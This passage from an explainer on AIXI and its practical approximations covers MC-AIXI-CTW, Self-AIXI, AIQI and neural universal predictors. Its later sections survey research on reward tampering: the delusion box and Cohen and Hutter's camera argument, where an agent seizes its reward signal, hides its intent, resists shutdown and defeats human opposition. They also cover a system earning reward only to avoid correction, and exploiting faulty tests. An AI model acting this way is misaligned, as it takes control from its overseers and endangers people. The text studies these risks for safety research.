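Hutter proves that AIXItl always claims at least as much reward as any agent within its time and length limits that has a short enough proof that it never overstates its expected reward. But an agent can claim less than it would actually get. Suppose one candidate proposes action A and can prove an expected reward of at least 0.4, while another proposes action B, which is really worth 0.8, but can prove only 0.3. AIXItl chooses A. It also excludes good agents that never overstate their reward if the proof of this is too long or doesn't exist. Switching between candidates causes trouble too, because each must continue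 from wherever the last one stopped.

Although AIXItl's code is very short, it is consistent with Legg's theorem. A sequence that contradicts AIXItl at every step takes a very long time to compute, because its program has to run AIXItl. AIXItl can miss this sequence because it only considers programs that are short and fast. Legg points out that his theorem also holds if complexity includes computing time, and by that measure AIXItl is enormously complex.

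Hutter uses encryption to show what an agent loses when its computing time is limited. In the RSA system, anyone who can split a large public number into its two prime factors can read the messages. AIXI could easily find the factors, because a very short program can find them by trial and error, and AIXI ignores how long a program takes to run. AIXItl could not do the same under any practical time limit.

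AIXItl keeps AIXI's aim. A candidate may work by any method internally, including rules of thumb that have nothing to do with reward, but it controls the next action only if its proven claim about future reward is the highest. Hutter expects AIXItl to behave more and more like AIXI as all its limits grow, though only "in some sense". He admits that the construction moves the problem of AI to a different level without solving it in practice.

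### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) introduced MC-AIXI-CTW, the first AIXI approximation that a workstation could run on more than trivial problems. The agent replaces AIXI's mixture of all programs with context-tree weighting, and its full search with Monte Carlo tree search.

Context-tree weighting predicts the next bit from the bits just before it. Each hypothesis is a tree of tests on those recent bits. A tree might check whether the last bit was a 1 and, if it was not, check the bit before that. Each branch ends with a count of the zeros and ones that have followed that pattern of bits. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the estimated probability that the next bit is a 1 is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). For one zero and three ones, that is 3.5/5, or 0.7.

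As in AIXI, simpler hypotheses get more weight. Five trees are possible if they use at most the last two bits. The tree that uses neither bit gets a weight of 1/2, and the other four get 1/8 each. With a limit of six bits, there are about 210 billion trees, and Veness and colleagues used limits of 32 to 96 bits.

No computer could consider so many trees one at a time. Context-tree weighting gets the exact weighted average of them all from a single large tree with counts at every branching point. At each such point, it combines two possibilities:

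$$P=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{stop}}+\tfrac12\,P_{0}\,P_{1}$$

The first term is the probability of the data seen there if no further question matters. The second is the probability if one more question does matter, with *P*₀ and *P*₁ covering the two possible answers. Calculating from the tips of the tree to its root takes work proportional to the number of bits the method looks back, whereas listing all the trees would take an astronomical amount.

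The agent writes actions, observations and rewards as bits and uses one large tree for each bit of the percept. It uses its past actions to make predictions, but does not predict the actions themselves. It predicts reward bits in the same way as observation bits.

The planner uses these predictions to imagine possible futures. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Starting from the present, the planner follows its existing tree of imagined futures, choosing actions that have looked good or that it has rarely tried, and drawing percepts at random from the model.
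2. When it reaches a point it has not considered before, it adds that point to the tree.
3. From there it plays on to the horizon with random actions.
4. It adds up the rewards along the way and updates the average for every action it took inside the tree.

To choose between actions in step 1, the planner rescales each action's average reward to lie between 0 and 1, then adds a bonus. The bonus is a constant times √(log *T*/*n*), where *T* is the number of simulations that have passed through this point and *n* is the number that tried the action. Suppose 90 of 100 simulations tried A, with an average of 0.6, and 10 tried B, with an average of 0.5. With a constant of 1, A scores about 0.83 and B about 1.18, so the planner tries B next. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best estimate.

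During a simulation, the model updates on the imagined percepts as if they were real, then undoes the changes. The plan can therefore account for what the agent would learn along the way, as expectimax does. Given unlimited simulations, the planner's estimates converge to those of a full expectimax search with the same horizon.

### The test games

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. In one, called Tiger, the agent faces two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger. Opening the door to the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the door to the tiger gives −100. Listening gives −1 and identifies the tiger's location correctly 85 per cent of the time. If the agent listens once and opens the door that seems safe, the expected reward from opening it is −6.5. If it listens twice and hears the same answer, the expected reward rises to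 about +6.7. In Extended Tiger, where the gold is worth 30, the agent can listen usefully only while sitting down and has to stand up before it can open a door.

The table gives the experience and search time the agent needed to get close to the best possible results on the eight smaller problems. The last column gives its results when the researchers replaced its tree search with a simpler planner, which tries each immediate action many times, following it with random actions each time. Rewards are averages per cycle, and their scales differ between games.

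| Problem | Cycles of experience | Search time per action | Reward with tree search | Reward with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
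| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The agent matched or beat two rival learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever the researchers could compare them. In poker, it averaged 0.06, which after rounding equals 1/18, the most that any player can average against that opponent. But it took five million cycles to reach that average, even though the game has only three cards. Tree search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the order of several actions matters. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their choice of modest tests, in which learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

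The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while four ghosts hunt it. The agent saw only part of the maze, receiving 16 bits per cycle about nearby walls, food it could smell or see, ghosts in its line of sight, and whether a power pill was in effect. The game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states. Even ignoring rewards, a full search four cycles ahead would have to consider about 5 × 10²¹ futures, but the agent learned the game using 500 simulations per action.

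Its average reward rose with more experience and with more simulations. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which turns them into prey, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors.

Veness and colleagues wrote that the agent had learned "a number of important concepts". This describes its play, since the program has no category for ghosts or food that it could attach a value to. It uses counts to predict bits, some of which encode reward, and searches for actions that lead to more reward. Like AIXI, it keeps no lasting estimate of how good an action is, except in any part of the search tree it carries over to the next cycle.

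### Where it departs from AIXI

MC-AIXI-CTW shares AIXI's aim but can represent far fewer hypotheses. In Pac-Man, each cycle takes 26 bits, so a tree that looks back 96 bits covers less than four cycles. If the agent saw something important five cycles ago and nothing since has reflected it, the information is lost. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

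The agent also learns differently from AIXI within that short memory. Suppose action A has brought a reward 1,000 times in a row, and a red light then comes on for the first time. Trees that don't split on the light give a reward a probability of more than 99.9 per cent. Trees that split on the light have no counts for red yet, so they give it a probability of 1/2. The agent will keep expecting a reward from A until it has seen A fail under the red light. AIXI could stop choosing A as soon as the light comes on, as in the earlier red-light example.

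In the tests, the agent also planned only 2 to 12 cycles ahead. Such a planner gives no value to exploration whose benefits come later than that, so the researchers had to make the agent act at random some of the time, a rule AIXI does not need. In Pac-Man, almost all of the agent's actions were random at first, and 37 per cent still were after 100,000 cycles.

Veness and colleagues argue that the agent's average reward should approach the best possible in environments that have fixed rules, depend on a limited stretch of recent history and allow recovery from any mistake. They offer no guarantee for other environments, and they concede that the argument is not completely rigorous.

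### Better questions and added knowledge

One remedy for the short memory is to build the trees from yes-or-no questions about the whole history. Veness and colleagues show that the same efficient calculation works for any chosen set of such questions, including questions written in formal logic. A designer could then give a Pac-Man agent the question "Have I eaten a power pill since I last saw a ghost?" Histories that differ in their raw bits but give the same answers count as the same situation. The agent can look much further back, but only for things the chosen questions cover.

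Choosing the questions builds knowledge into the agent, a step AIXI does not need. Hutter points out that one can instead show AIXI a description of its environment in the first cycle. Suppose the environment's program is 10,000 bits long and the description supplies all but 100 of those bits. The limit on AIXI's total squared prediction error then falls from about 6,900 to about 69. Giving MC-AIXI-CTW the same description would achieve little, because the text would drop out of its memory within a few cycles.

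A designer can instead add an expert's model to the mixture. Veness and colleagues note that a weighted average of two mixtures is also a valid mixture, so the agent can hold both and shift weight toward whichever predicts better. If each starts with half the weight, the limit on total squared error is at most ln 2, or about 0.7, higher than with the better one alone. A good expert model may therefore greatly reduce the experience the agent needs, while a wrong one does little harm.

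Researchers are still working on the more general mixtures. In August 2026 Wyeth posted *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*. A computable measure is a hypothesis whose probabilities a program can calculate and which always add up to 1, so none is left over for the possibility that the world ends. No algorithm can list all such hypotheses and nothing else, because it would have to determine which programs always finish their calculations. An anytime algorithm suits this problem because it can revise its answers as it runs. Such a mixture would replace only the learning half of AIXI, and the agent would still have to search for a good action.

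Veness and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation the search needs. They trained a second predictor on the actions the planner usually chose, and used it in place of random actions to play out the simulated futures. This improved results in the cheese maze, and they report similar behaviour in the other problems they tried. The choice of these actions would not affect the final estimates if simulations were unlimited, but it affects them considerably when there are only a few hundred, so the agent's past choices begin to influence its later ones.

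## Approximations that learn which actions are good

An agent that plans by search repeats much of its work. In the Tiger game, MC-AIXI-CTW spent more than ten seconds choosing each action, and after the next percept it had to search again. If an agent has stored an estimate of how good each action is, it only has to compare the estimates. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes learning as a way to do computation once, store it and reuse it.

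Some of the strongest game-playing programs combine search and learning. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, and its successor MuZero search through possible moves and then train a neural network to predict the moves the search rated best. The next search starts from the network's predictions, so it gets further with the same amount of computation. Catt and colleagues point out that engineers adopted this method because it worked, and that there was little theory about when it leads to the best policy. They ask what would happen to AIXI if prediction replaced nearly all of its search.

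### Self-AIXI

Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's mixture of environments and adds a mixture of policies, each of which is a hypothesis about how the agent itself behaves. After every action, the agent raises the weight of the policies that gave that action a high probability and lowers the weight of the others, just as it reweights environments after a percept. Given a history *h*, it then takes the action

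$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

Here ω and *w* are the current weights of policies and environments. The last term is the expected discounted reward in environment *ν* if the agent takes action *a* now and follows policy *π* from then on.

AIXI's equation maximizes over the present action and every future one, but Self-AIXI's maximizes only over the present action. Self-AIXI assumes that it will later behave as it predicts, and improves on that predicted behavior only in its present action. The improved action then enters the history, so the policy mixture learns to expect such actions, and the next estimate assumes a slightly better policy.

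Suppose that going right gives a reward of 0.6, and going left leads to a room with two buttons, one giving a reward of 1 and the other 0. AIXI can predict which button gives 1, so it values going left at 1. Self-AIXI can predict this too, and would press that button if it were in the room. But if its policy mixture assigns only a 1 per cent probability to pressing it, Self-AIXI values going left at 0.01 and goes right.

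If the same choice keeps coming up, the mistake can be permanent, because an agent that never enters the room collects no evidence about what it would do there.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI in the following sense. The gap between the two agents' values under the mixture of environments shrinks to zero over time, averaged over the histories that Self-AIXI might produce in the true environment. The proof assumes that:

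- the true environment is in the agent's class of environments;
- Self-AIXI's own policy is in its class of policies;
- a constant factor γ discounts future rewards;
- the agent is eventually "sensible off-policy".

The last assumption rules out cases like the room. After each possible next action, the agent's predicted behaviour may lose value compared with the best behaviour. On average, the largest of these losses may exceed the loss after the action actually taken only by a fixed percentage below 1/γ − 1, which is about 1 per cent for γ = 0.99. If the choice between left and right comes up every two cycles, the excess is about 5 per cent, so the theorem does not apply. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes of environments, but do not prove it.

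Catt and colleagues can show that the two agents eventually earn equally well in the true environment, and not just under the mixture, only if the mixture also comes to predict correctly what would happen with AIXI acting instead. Self-AIXI's experience guarantees accurate predictions only for its own actions. They also prove that Self-AIXI is self-optimising wherever some policy is, but this theorem requires Self-AIXI's predicted behaviour to be nearly as good as that of policies that succeed. They have not yet found an interesting class in which all the theorem's conditions hold.

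Following an objection by Wyeth, Kim and Lee call the assumptions behind the convergence proof unjustified, and they repair the proof by making the agent act at random with a small probability τ. In the example, such an agent eventually enters the room, presses the button that gives reward, and learns what it does. The repaired proof does not need the off-policy assumption, but it still needs the true environment and the agent's own policy to be in their respective classes. The random actions also cause a small permanent loss.

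Catt and colleagues also tested five of the games from the MC-AIXI-CTW tests, with one run of 10,000 cycles per game. Their version still used tree search, with 500 simulations per action, but it chose actions in the simulated futures by predicting its own behaviour instead of at random. It scored well above the original in the cheese maze (1.08 against −1.0), Tiger (0.5 against −0.29) and the 4 × 4 grid (0.24 against 0), and about the same in the other two. One run per game is weak evidence, and Veness and colleagues had already reported gains from a very similar method. The experiment shows self-prediction improving a tree search, which is a weaker result than the theory predicts.

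### AIQI

Self-AIXI still needs a model of its environment to work out how much reward each policy would earn. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), has no such model and instead uses universal induction to predict how much reward will follow if it takes a given action now.

The quantity it predicts is a rounded sum of the next *H* rewards:

$$z_t=\frac1M\Big\lfloor M(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\Big\rfloor$$

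The factor 1 − γ keeps the sum between 0 and 1, and the brackets round it down to one of *M* levels. If γ is 0.5, *H* is 3 and the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 1, the sum is 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625, which rounds down to *z* = 0.6 with ten levels.

AIQI cannot compute this number until the rewards have arrived, which for cycle 10 in this example is after cycle 12. Kim and Lee therefore have AIQI write returns into the history only at every *N*th cycle, where *N* is at least *H*, and use *N* separate predictors that take turns. With *N* at 3, the predictor for cycle 13 has the returns for cycles 10, 7, 4 and 1, all of them complete. Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture that gives a probability to every level of return for every action. AIQI takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with probability τ it picks one at random.

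When AIQI chooses the action that looks best, its behaviour changes, which changes the returns its predictors have to learn. Kim and Lee prove that, for any tolerance ε, one can set *H*, *M*, *N* and τ so that, with probability 1, the gap between the best future reward available and the reward AIQI can expect eventually stays at or below ε. They cite a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this for any ε below 1/4. AIQI also comes within ε of AIXI's value under the environment mixture.

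As with Thompson sampling, the agent is compared with the best policy from the same point on, so it still counts as optimal even if exploring has led it into a trap.

The theorem's main assumption, which Kim and Lee call a *grain of truth*, is that each predictor's class contains the true distribution of AIQI's returns. That distribution depends on how AIQI acts, and AIQI's actions depend on the predictors, so the requirement is circular. A known way to resolve the circularity is a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and randomises where a definite answer would produce a contradiction. This shows that the assumption is consistent, though practical predictors may not meet it.

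AIQI differs from AIXI most clearly when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Kim and Lee prove this with a task of several steps. In an illustrative version, a safe first move always gives a reward of 0.3 at the end, while a bold first move gives 1 if every later step is correct and 0 otherwise. A demonstrator often tries the bold move but then completes the task only 15 per cent of the time. From these records AIQI learns an expected reward of 0.15 for the bold move and 0.3 for the safe one, so it chooses the safe move. AIXI can use the same records to work out the rules, and it then makes the bold move and completes the task. AIQI's estimates are correct for the demonstrator but don't include the reward a better player could get.

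In tests on three of the small games, with eight runs per game, a version of AIQI built on context-tree weighting earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time. The results show that skipping the search saves time in simple games, but the theorem does not explain them, because the experiments used settings far from those it requires. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the theorem requires 10,000 levels of return, a horizon of 917 cycles, and one random action in 10,000. The experiments used 9 or 13 levels and horizons of 2 to 12 cycles, and they left out the gap between *H* and *N* on which the proof relies.

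### Networks trained on random programs

The mixtures in Self-AIXI and AIQI are still ideals that would have to be approximated, and neural networks are the obvious candidates for doing so. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train networks to approximate Solomonoff induction.

Their method relies on sampling from the universal prior. No program can calculate this prior, but anyone can sample from it by feeding random bits to a universal machine and recording the output. A network trained to predict many such outputs, with a penalty for giving low probability to the symbol that comes next, does best if its probabilities match those of the mixture that produced the data. With unlimited data, running time and capacity, and training that always found the best settings, it would become a Solomonoff predictor. Its parameters stay fixed at test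 time, but it still adapts to each new sequence as it reads because it has learned a procedure for doing so.

To keep the computation practical, Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions, ran each for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They trained five kinds of network at three sizes, each on 64 million sequences, without showing the networks the programs. They also proved that sampling can favour more interesting programs without losing universality, provided every program keeps some chance of appearing. In their language, this raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

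Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on simpler data, for which context-tree weighting is the ideal predictor. On this data, the largest Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, matched the ideal almost exactly. Nobody can compute the ideal for random programs, so they compared the networks with a loose bound calculated from the programs. All the networks beat it, and larger ones did better. Transformers trained only on random programs also did slightly better on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, which suggests they had learned some generally useful patterns.

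The Transformers failed, however, on test sequences four times as long as those in training, while the LSTM, an older type of network, did better. The networks were small, and the failure is not evidence about the sequence lengths current language models can handle. But it shows that a network can match an ideal predictor under training conditions without learning a method that works beyond them. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share Solomonoff induction's universality.

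Li and Teng (2026) have since worked out in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* how much a small imperfection can matter. Suppose a network's average loss over a whole sequence exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most η bits. Then its total squared prediction error, averaged over environments in proportion to their weights, exceeds the ideal's by at most about 0.7η. But in a single environment of weight *w*, the increase can be as large as η/*w*, up to a constant factor.

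Their construction starts with an environment that prints one fixed sequence, whose opening has a probability of, say, one in a million under the mixture. After that opening, coin flips replace an ideal predictor's next 10,000 predictions. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss when the opening occurs, so together they add at most 0.01 bits to the average loss, which a test of average performance would hardly detect. But in that environment, the predictor does no better than chance for 10,000 predictions in a row, while Solomonoff induction would make few mistakes.

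Li and Teng suggest giving important but rare tasks a larger share of the training data. If a family of tasks makes up a tenth of the data, the most that imperfect training can add to the average error on those tasks no longer depends on how rare they were originally. The paper is new, and Li and Teng drafted the proofs with AI tools, then checked and revised them.

*From SLT to AIT* derives error bounds for a form of Solomonoff induction limited to what a computer can run, in the hope of explaining how neural networks generalise. The bounds are weaker than Solomonoff's, but they still depend only partly on the choice of programming language.

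### Are language models approximations of AIXI?

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt might be a sign of rough Solomonoff induction. Some researchers who study AIXI go further and call language models the best known approximation of AIXI.

This is plausible for the predictive half of AIXI. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous range of material, and the argument about matching a mixture also applies to that training. MC-AIXI-CTW can predict only from its last few dozen bits, whereas a language model can use a long document. The language model's training data also come from people, so they give more weight to what people care about than the output of random programs would. This makes the model's starting assumptions more useful, and also quite different from a universal prior over programs.

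AIXI chooses actions as well as predicting, and good prediction alone does not make a learner choose as AIXI would. Given the record of a chess game between two beginners, a good text predictor gives high probability to a beginner's next move. AIXI, rewarded for winning, would use the same record to learn the rules and then look for the move most likely to win. Improving the text predictor makes it better at predicting beginners' moves. Ortega's imitating agent shows that a complete agent can be built on universal prediction without making it maximize reward. MC-AIXI-CTW is a far weaker predictor than a language model, but it chooses actions more as AIXI does.

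One way to make a language model choose actions is to search through the futures it predicts, as MC-AIXI-CTW does with its own model. Catt and colleagues propose another, Self-AIXI, in which a strong sequence predictor forecasts both the environment and the agent's own actions, and the agent maximizes expected reward over only its next action. They warn that replacing the Bayesian mixtures with a black-box predictor loses the guarantees. It also loses the ability to inspect the agent's model of itself separately from its model of the world, which they regard as a safety advantage.

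Developers commonly take a third route and train the language model further with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earned reward more likely. This training stores the results of past rewards in the network's parameters, so it has more in common with AIQI than with AIXI's search. Neither theorem covers it, because the network is not a Bayesian mixture and nobody has shown that the network contains a grain of truth. The claim that language models approximate AIXI is therefore much better supported for their predictions than for their choice of actions.

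### Before convergence, and outside the model class

Even an agent that met every assumption could behave unlike AIXI for a very long time, because the theorems for Self-AIXI and AIQI don't limit how long convergence takes. For example, an agent that repeated one arbitrary action for a million cycles and then switched to AIXI's policy would satisfy the Self-AIXI theorem, because its gap would be zero from then on.

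For ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and two possible actions, Kim and Lee's proof guarantees the result only once the predictors' error has fallen below 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰. The threshold is so small because the agent learns about unfamiliar courses of action only through random moves, and a particular sequence of several hundred random moves almost never occurs. AIQI may well do much better than this in practice, but the theorem would not explain why.

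The earlier red-light example shows how differently the agents can behave in the meantime. AIXI stops choosing action A as soon as the light comes on, because the light rules out every program that predicts further reward for A.

- Self-AIXI has the same mixture of environments, so it also expects no reward from A in that cycle. If B pays immediately and the choice does not affect later rewards, it switches just as fast. It can lag where the benefit of switching depends on several good choices later, as in the room with the buttons.
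- AIQI has no hypotheses about what colour the light will be, so the light cannot rule any out. Its predictors can take the light into account, but it changes their weights only when a return is complete. It may go on choosing A until enough returns have come in.

AIQI and the repaired Self-AIXI are both proven to end up close to the best possible value. Predicting what either would do in the cycle after the light comes on requires knowing what it has stored and when it revises that information.

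The other gap concerns environments outside the agent's class. A network's class is limited to what its architecture can represent and its training can find, and the real world is almost certainly not in it. Catt and colleagues expect Self-AIXI to perform well if its class of policies contains one close to the best, but leave the detailed analysis to future work.

Li and Teng give a partial answer for prediction. Suppose no environment is more than *C* times as common in use as it was in training. If η is 0.01 bits and *C* is 100, the total added squared error is at most about 9, compared with 0.007 when use matches training exactly. If an environment encountered in use had no weight in training, no finite *C* exists, and the theorem sets no limit on the error there, however low the average loss.

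## The view that stronger approximations come to pursue reward as AIXI does

Under the theorems about Self-AIXI and AIQI, a learner can keep misleading habits for a very long time. Some researchers who study AIXI still expect practical learners to lose those habits as they become stronger. They think training on longer and more varied tasks pushes a learner to work out what brings reward and plan to get as much of it as possible. They consider this dangerous because an agent like AIXI would take control of its own reward if it could.

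### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered what agents modelled on AIXI would do if they could alter their own inputs. Their "delusion box" sits between the agent and the rest of the environment. With each action, the agent also sends the box a program, which the box applies to the next observation and reward before passing them on. The box stands for any such shortcut a capable agent might find in the real world, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward. Researchers call it *wireheading* when an agent gains reward by taking over the signal instead of doing the intended task.

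Ring and Orseau compared four agents that learn and plan as AIXI does but have different aims. The reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is an example, programs the box to give it a reward of 1 in every cycle. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and *r̄* the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P* per cycle. Not using it is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), so the agent uses the box no later than when

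$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is 2/3 if honest work earns 0.5 per cycle, and about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. In practice the agent might start sooner, because the calculation assumes that in a world without a box, honest work would earn the maximum and trying to use a box would earn nothing.

The goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the score halves with every cycle of delay. It uses the box to produce those observations. If this takes 3 cycles and reaching the real goal takes 10, the agent will try the box even if it assigns a probability of just over 1/128 to the box existing. The prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for every observation it predicts correctly, uses the box to make its observations perfectly predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can,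 avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from inputs it has written itself.

The reinforcement-learning agent can protect its use of the box because it overwrites only its reward and can still see everything else, whereas the other two agents that use the box have to replace their observations and so blind themselves to the world. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the only alternative to the original code is a program that sets the box to give a reward of 0. The agent then gets a reward of 1 exactly as long as its original code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is survival.

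Ring and Orseau argue for these results and prove them only where they could. They assume that the agent has explored enough to suspect that the box exists, that using the box carries no penalty, and that the rest of the environment has no access to the program in it. A robot would have to find its reward hardware before tampering with it, and its owners might notice.

### The screen and the camera

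Cohen, Hutter and Osborne addressed the question of discovery in a 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen and Hutter summarise the argument in an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They imagine a magic box whose screen shows a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

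In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that the magic box removes the problem of measuring how good the world is, so any remaining trouble must come from somewhere else. Asked why one couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better, he answers that there is no clear way to turn that instruction into a program that selects actions from observations.

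In all the agent's experience, its reward has equalled both the number on the screen and the number the camera recorded. Reward could measure either one, and these two hypotheses predict different rewards if someone puts a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The agent can test them by putting the paper there itself. It will then get a reward of 1 whatever the screen shows, which refutes the hypothesis that reward measures the number on the screen. From then on, the agent tries to maximize the number its camera records.

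The test risks little reward compared with what the agent might gain. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per cycle by improving the world and has 100 cycles left. Placing the paper takes one cycle, so the agent loses at most 0.6. If reward follows the camera, the agent can then collect 1 instead of 0.6 in each of the other 99 cycles, a gain of 39.6. The test is worthwhile if the camera hypothesis has a probability above 0.6/39.6, or about 1.5 per cent. With 1,000 cycles left, the threshold falls to about 0.15 per cent.

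The argument depends on several assumptions, which Cohen and Hutter consider plausible:

- **The agent thinks of both hypotheses.** A weak learner may never distinguish the screen from the camera, but a person would, and an advanced agent should do at least as well.
- **It has no strong initial conviction that the screen is what counts.** If the screen hypothesis had a program 10 bits shorter, the camera hypothesis would start with about a thousandth of its weight. The agent with 1,000 cycles left would then not bother with the test, though one with 10,000 would.
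- **It is rational about gathering information.** It has to see that a small loss now can pay for itself later, as AIXI does.
- **The test risks little reward.** An agent that expected people to switch it off for trying could lose nearly everything, and might wait until nobody could stop it.
- **It can gain lasting control of its feedback.** Some sequence of actions open to the agent must lead to that much power.
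- **It would defeat people who tried to stop it.** Cohen and Hutter assume that a sufficiently advanced agent would win such a contest.

The assumption about initial convictions is less demanding than it may seem. Both hypotheses have to describe the screen, the camera and the space between them to predict what the agent observes, so there is little reason for one program to be much longer than the other. Even without a test, AIXI would drop the screen hypothesis at once if a smudge on the lens made a 0.3 on the screen look like 0.8 and the reward was 0.8.

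The last two assumptions lead to the catastrophe. An agent that already sees a 1 can still raise the chance of seeing a 1 in every future cycle by guarding the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and people. More energy always reduces the risk a little further, so the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. This step assumes that the agent plans very far ahead, since one that cared only about the next hour might cover the camera and do little else. Cohen and Hutter therefore suggest banning agents that plan over the long term with extensive computation in environments that include humans.

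### From AIXI to trained networks

The argument applies to any agent that plans ahead and weighs hypotheses about the source of its reward, but a trained neural network may do neither. Developers use reward to adjust the network's parameters during training, and the finished network typically runs without it. Alex Turner has objected on these grounds that reward shapes a network's behavior without becoming its goal.

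Those who expect convergence reply that networks will soon be in much the same position as AIXI, receiving rewards throughout their lifetimes. Developers want to give models tasks that last for weeks and to keep training them as they work. A competent model could probably infer from the updates how well it was doing, and developers might include the reward in its input to make it easier to steer.

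The main argument for this view is that neural networks are powerful because they generalise well, and a network that generalises well enough should behave somewhat as AIXI does. A network trained only on chess might do well by valuing captured pieces, but that rule is no use in programming or medicine. As tasks become more varied, fewer rules of thumb work in all of them, whereas finding out what earns reward and doing it always works. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* similarly argues that long and varied tasks strongly favour exploring and planning to maximise reward, though it accepts that models probably rely on rules of thumb in very short tasks.

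Proponents recognise that this could fail in three ways:

- The change from training to deployment might matter. If developers stop using rewards to update the network, whatever it pursued in training may no longer make sense, and its behaviour becomes hard to predict.
- A very capable system might come to see itself differently. It might realise that it is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world it acts on, and that its reward is just another physical process. It could then stop caring about reward but keep earning it, to avoid correction, until it had a chance to do something else.
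- The network might never have aimed at reward. It might have learned to pursue something that coincided with reward in training, until a new year, a new president or a very strange prompt separated the two. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation.

Proponents of this view reply, especially to the worry about goal misgeneralisation, that training already takes a network through several large changes and selects for little except getting reward. They also ask why a new date would upset the network's goals but not its abilities.

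This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the same abilities can serve different goals. A network that writes code to pass the tests needs the same knowledge of programming as one that writes code to produce working software, and if the tests are accurate, both get the same reward. Varied tasks eliminate narrow goals such as capturing pieces, but not broad ones such as doing what the instructions ask. Only a faulty test distinguishes this goal from the pursuit of reward, as the piece of paper distinguishes the screen from the camera. If training includes many faulty tests and the network finds the faults, training favours the pursuit of reward. The argument from generalisation therefore depends on how often training rewards are wrong, as well as on how varied the tasks are.

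Even AIXI can behave as if it had the wrong goal. If it has a dogmatic prior that favours a false account of where reward comes from, it may act on that account forever. It would still be maximizing expected reward, but its behaviour could look a lot like goal misgeneralisation.

### What AIXI Labs claims

In July 2026 a new safety organisation, AIXI Labs, announced that it would study advanced AI through variants of AIXI. It believes that reinforcement learners that plan over long periods and never stop learning "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. It adds that this claim needs to be more rigorous, and that it is unsure what path such agents would take and how closely they would approach AIXI. It gives four examples of open questions:

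- How should one model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve? AIXI never has to do this, because Hutter places it outside its environment.
- How do limits on computation and model size interact with the preference for simplicity? A hypothesis with a very short program may take far too long to run, so a real learner may settle on a longer one that it can use.
- How should an ideal predictor turn the universal prior, whose weights do not add up to 1, into ordinary probabilities?
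- Is there a limit-computable predictor better than Solomonoff induction? If there is, powerful learners might converge on an agent that uses it instead.

AIXI Labs offers these questions only as examples, but none of them is about whether an agent trained with reward would aim at reward at all. This omission matters most to anyone who doubts the convergence claim.

Wyeth, one of its researchers, provisionally takes what the announcement calls a "modest stance", which is that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. Unlike textbook reinforcement learning, the model allows for catastrophic mistakes. On this view, AIXI would be worth studying even if no trained system ever converged on it.

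### Reward as a signal

A commenter on the announcement objected that it conflates two claims. The commenter found it plausible that one can define a series of reinforcement learners that converge on something like AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that the systems people train in practice will converge on it as they improve.

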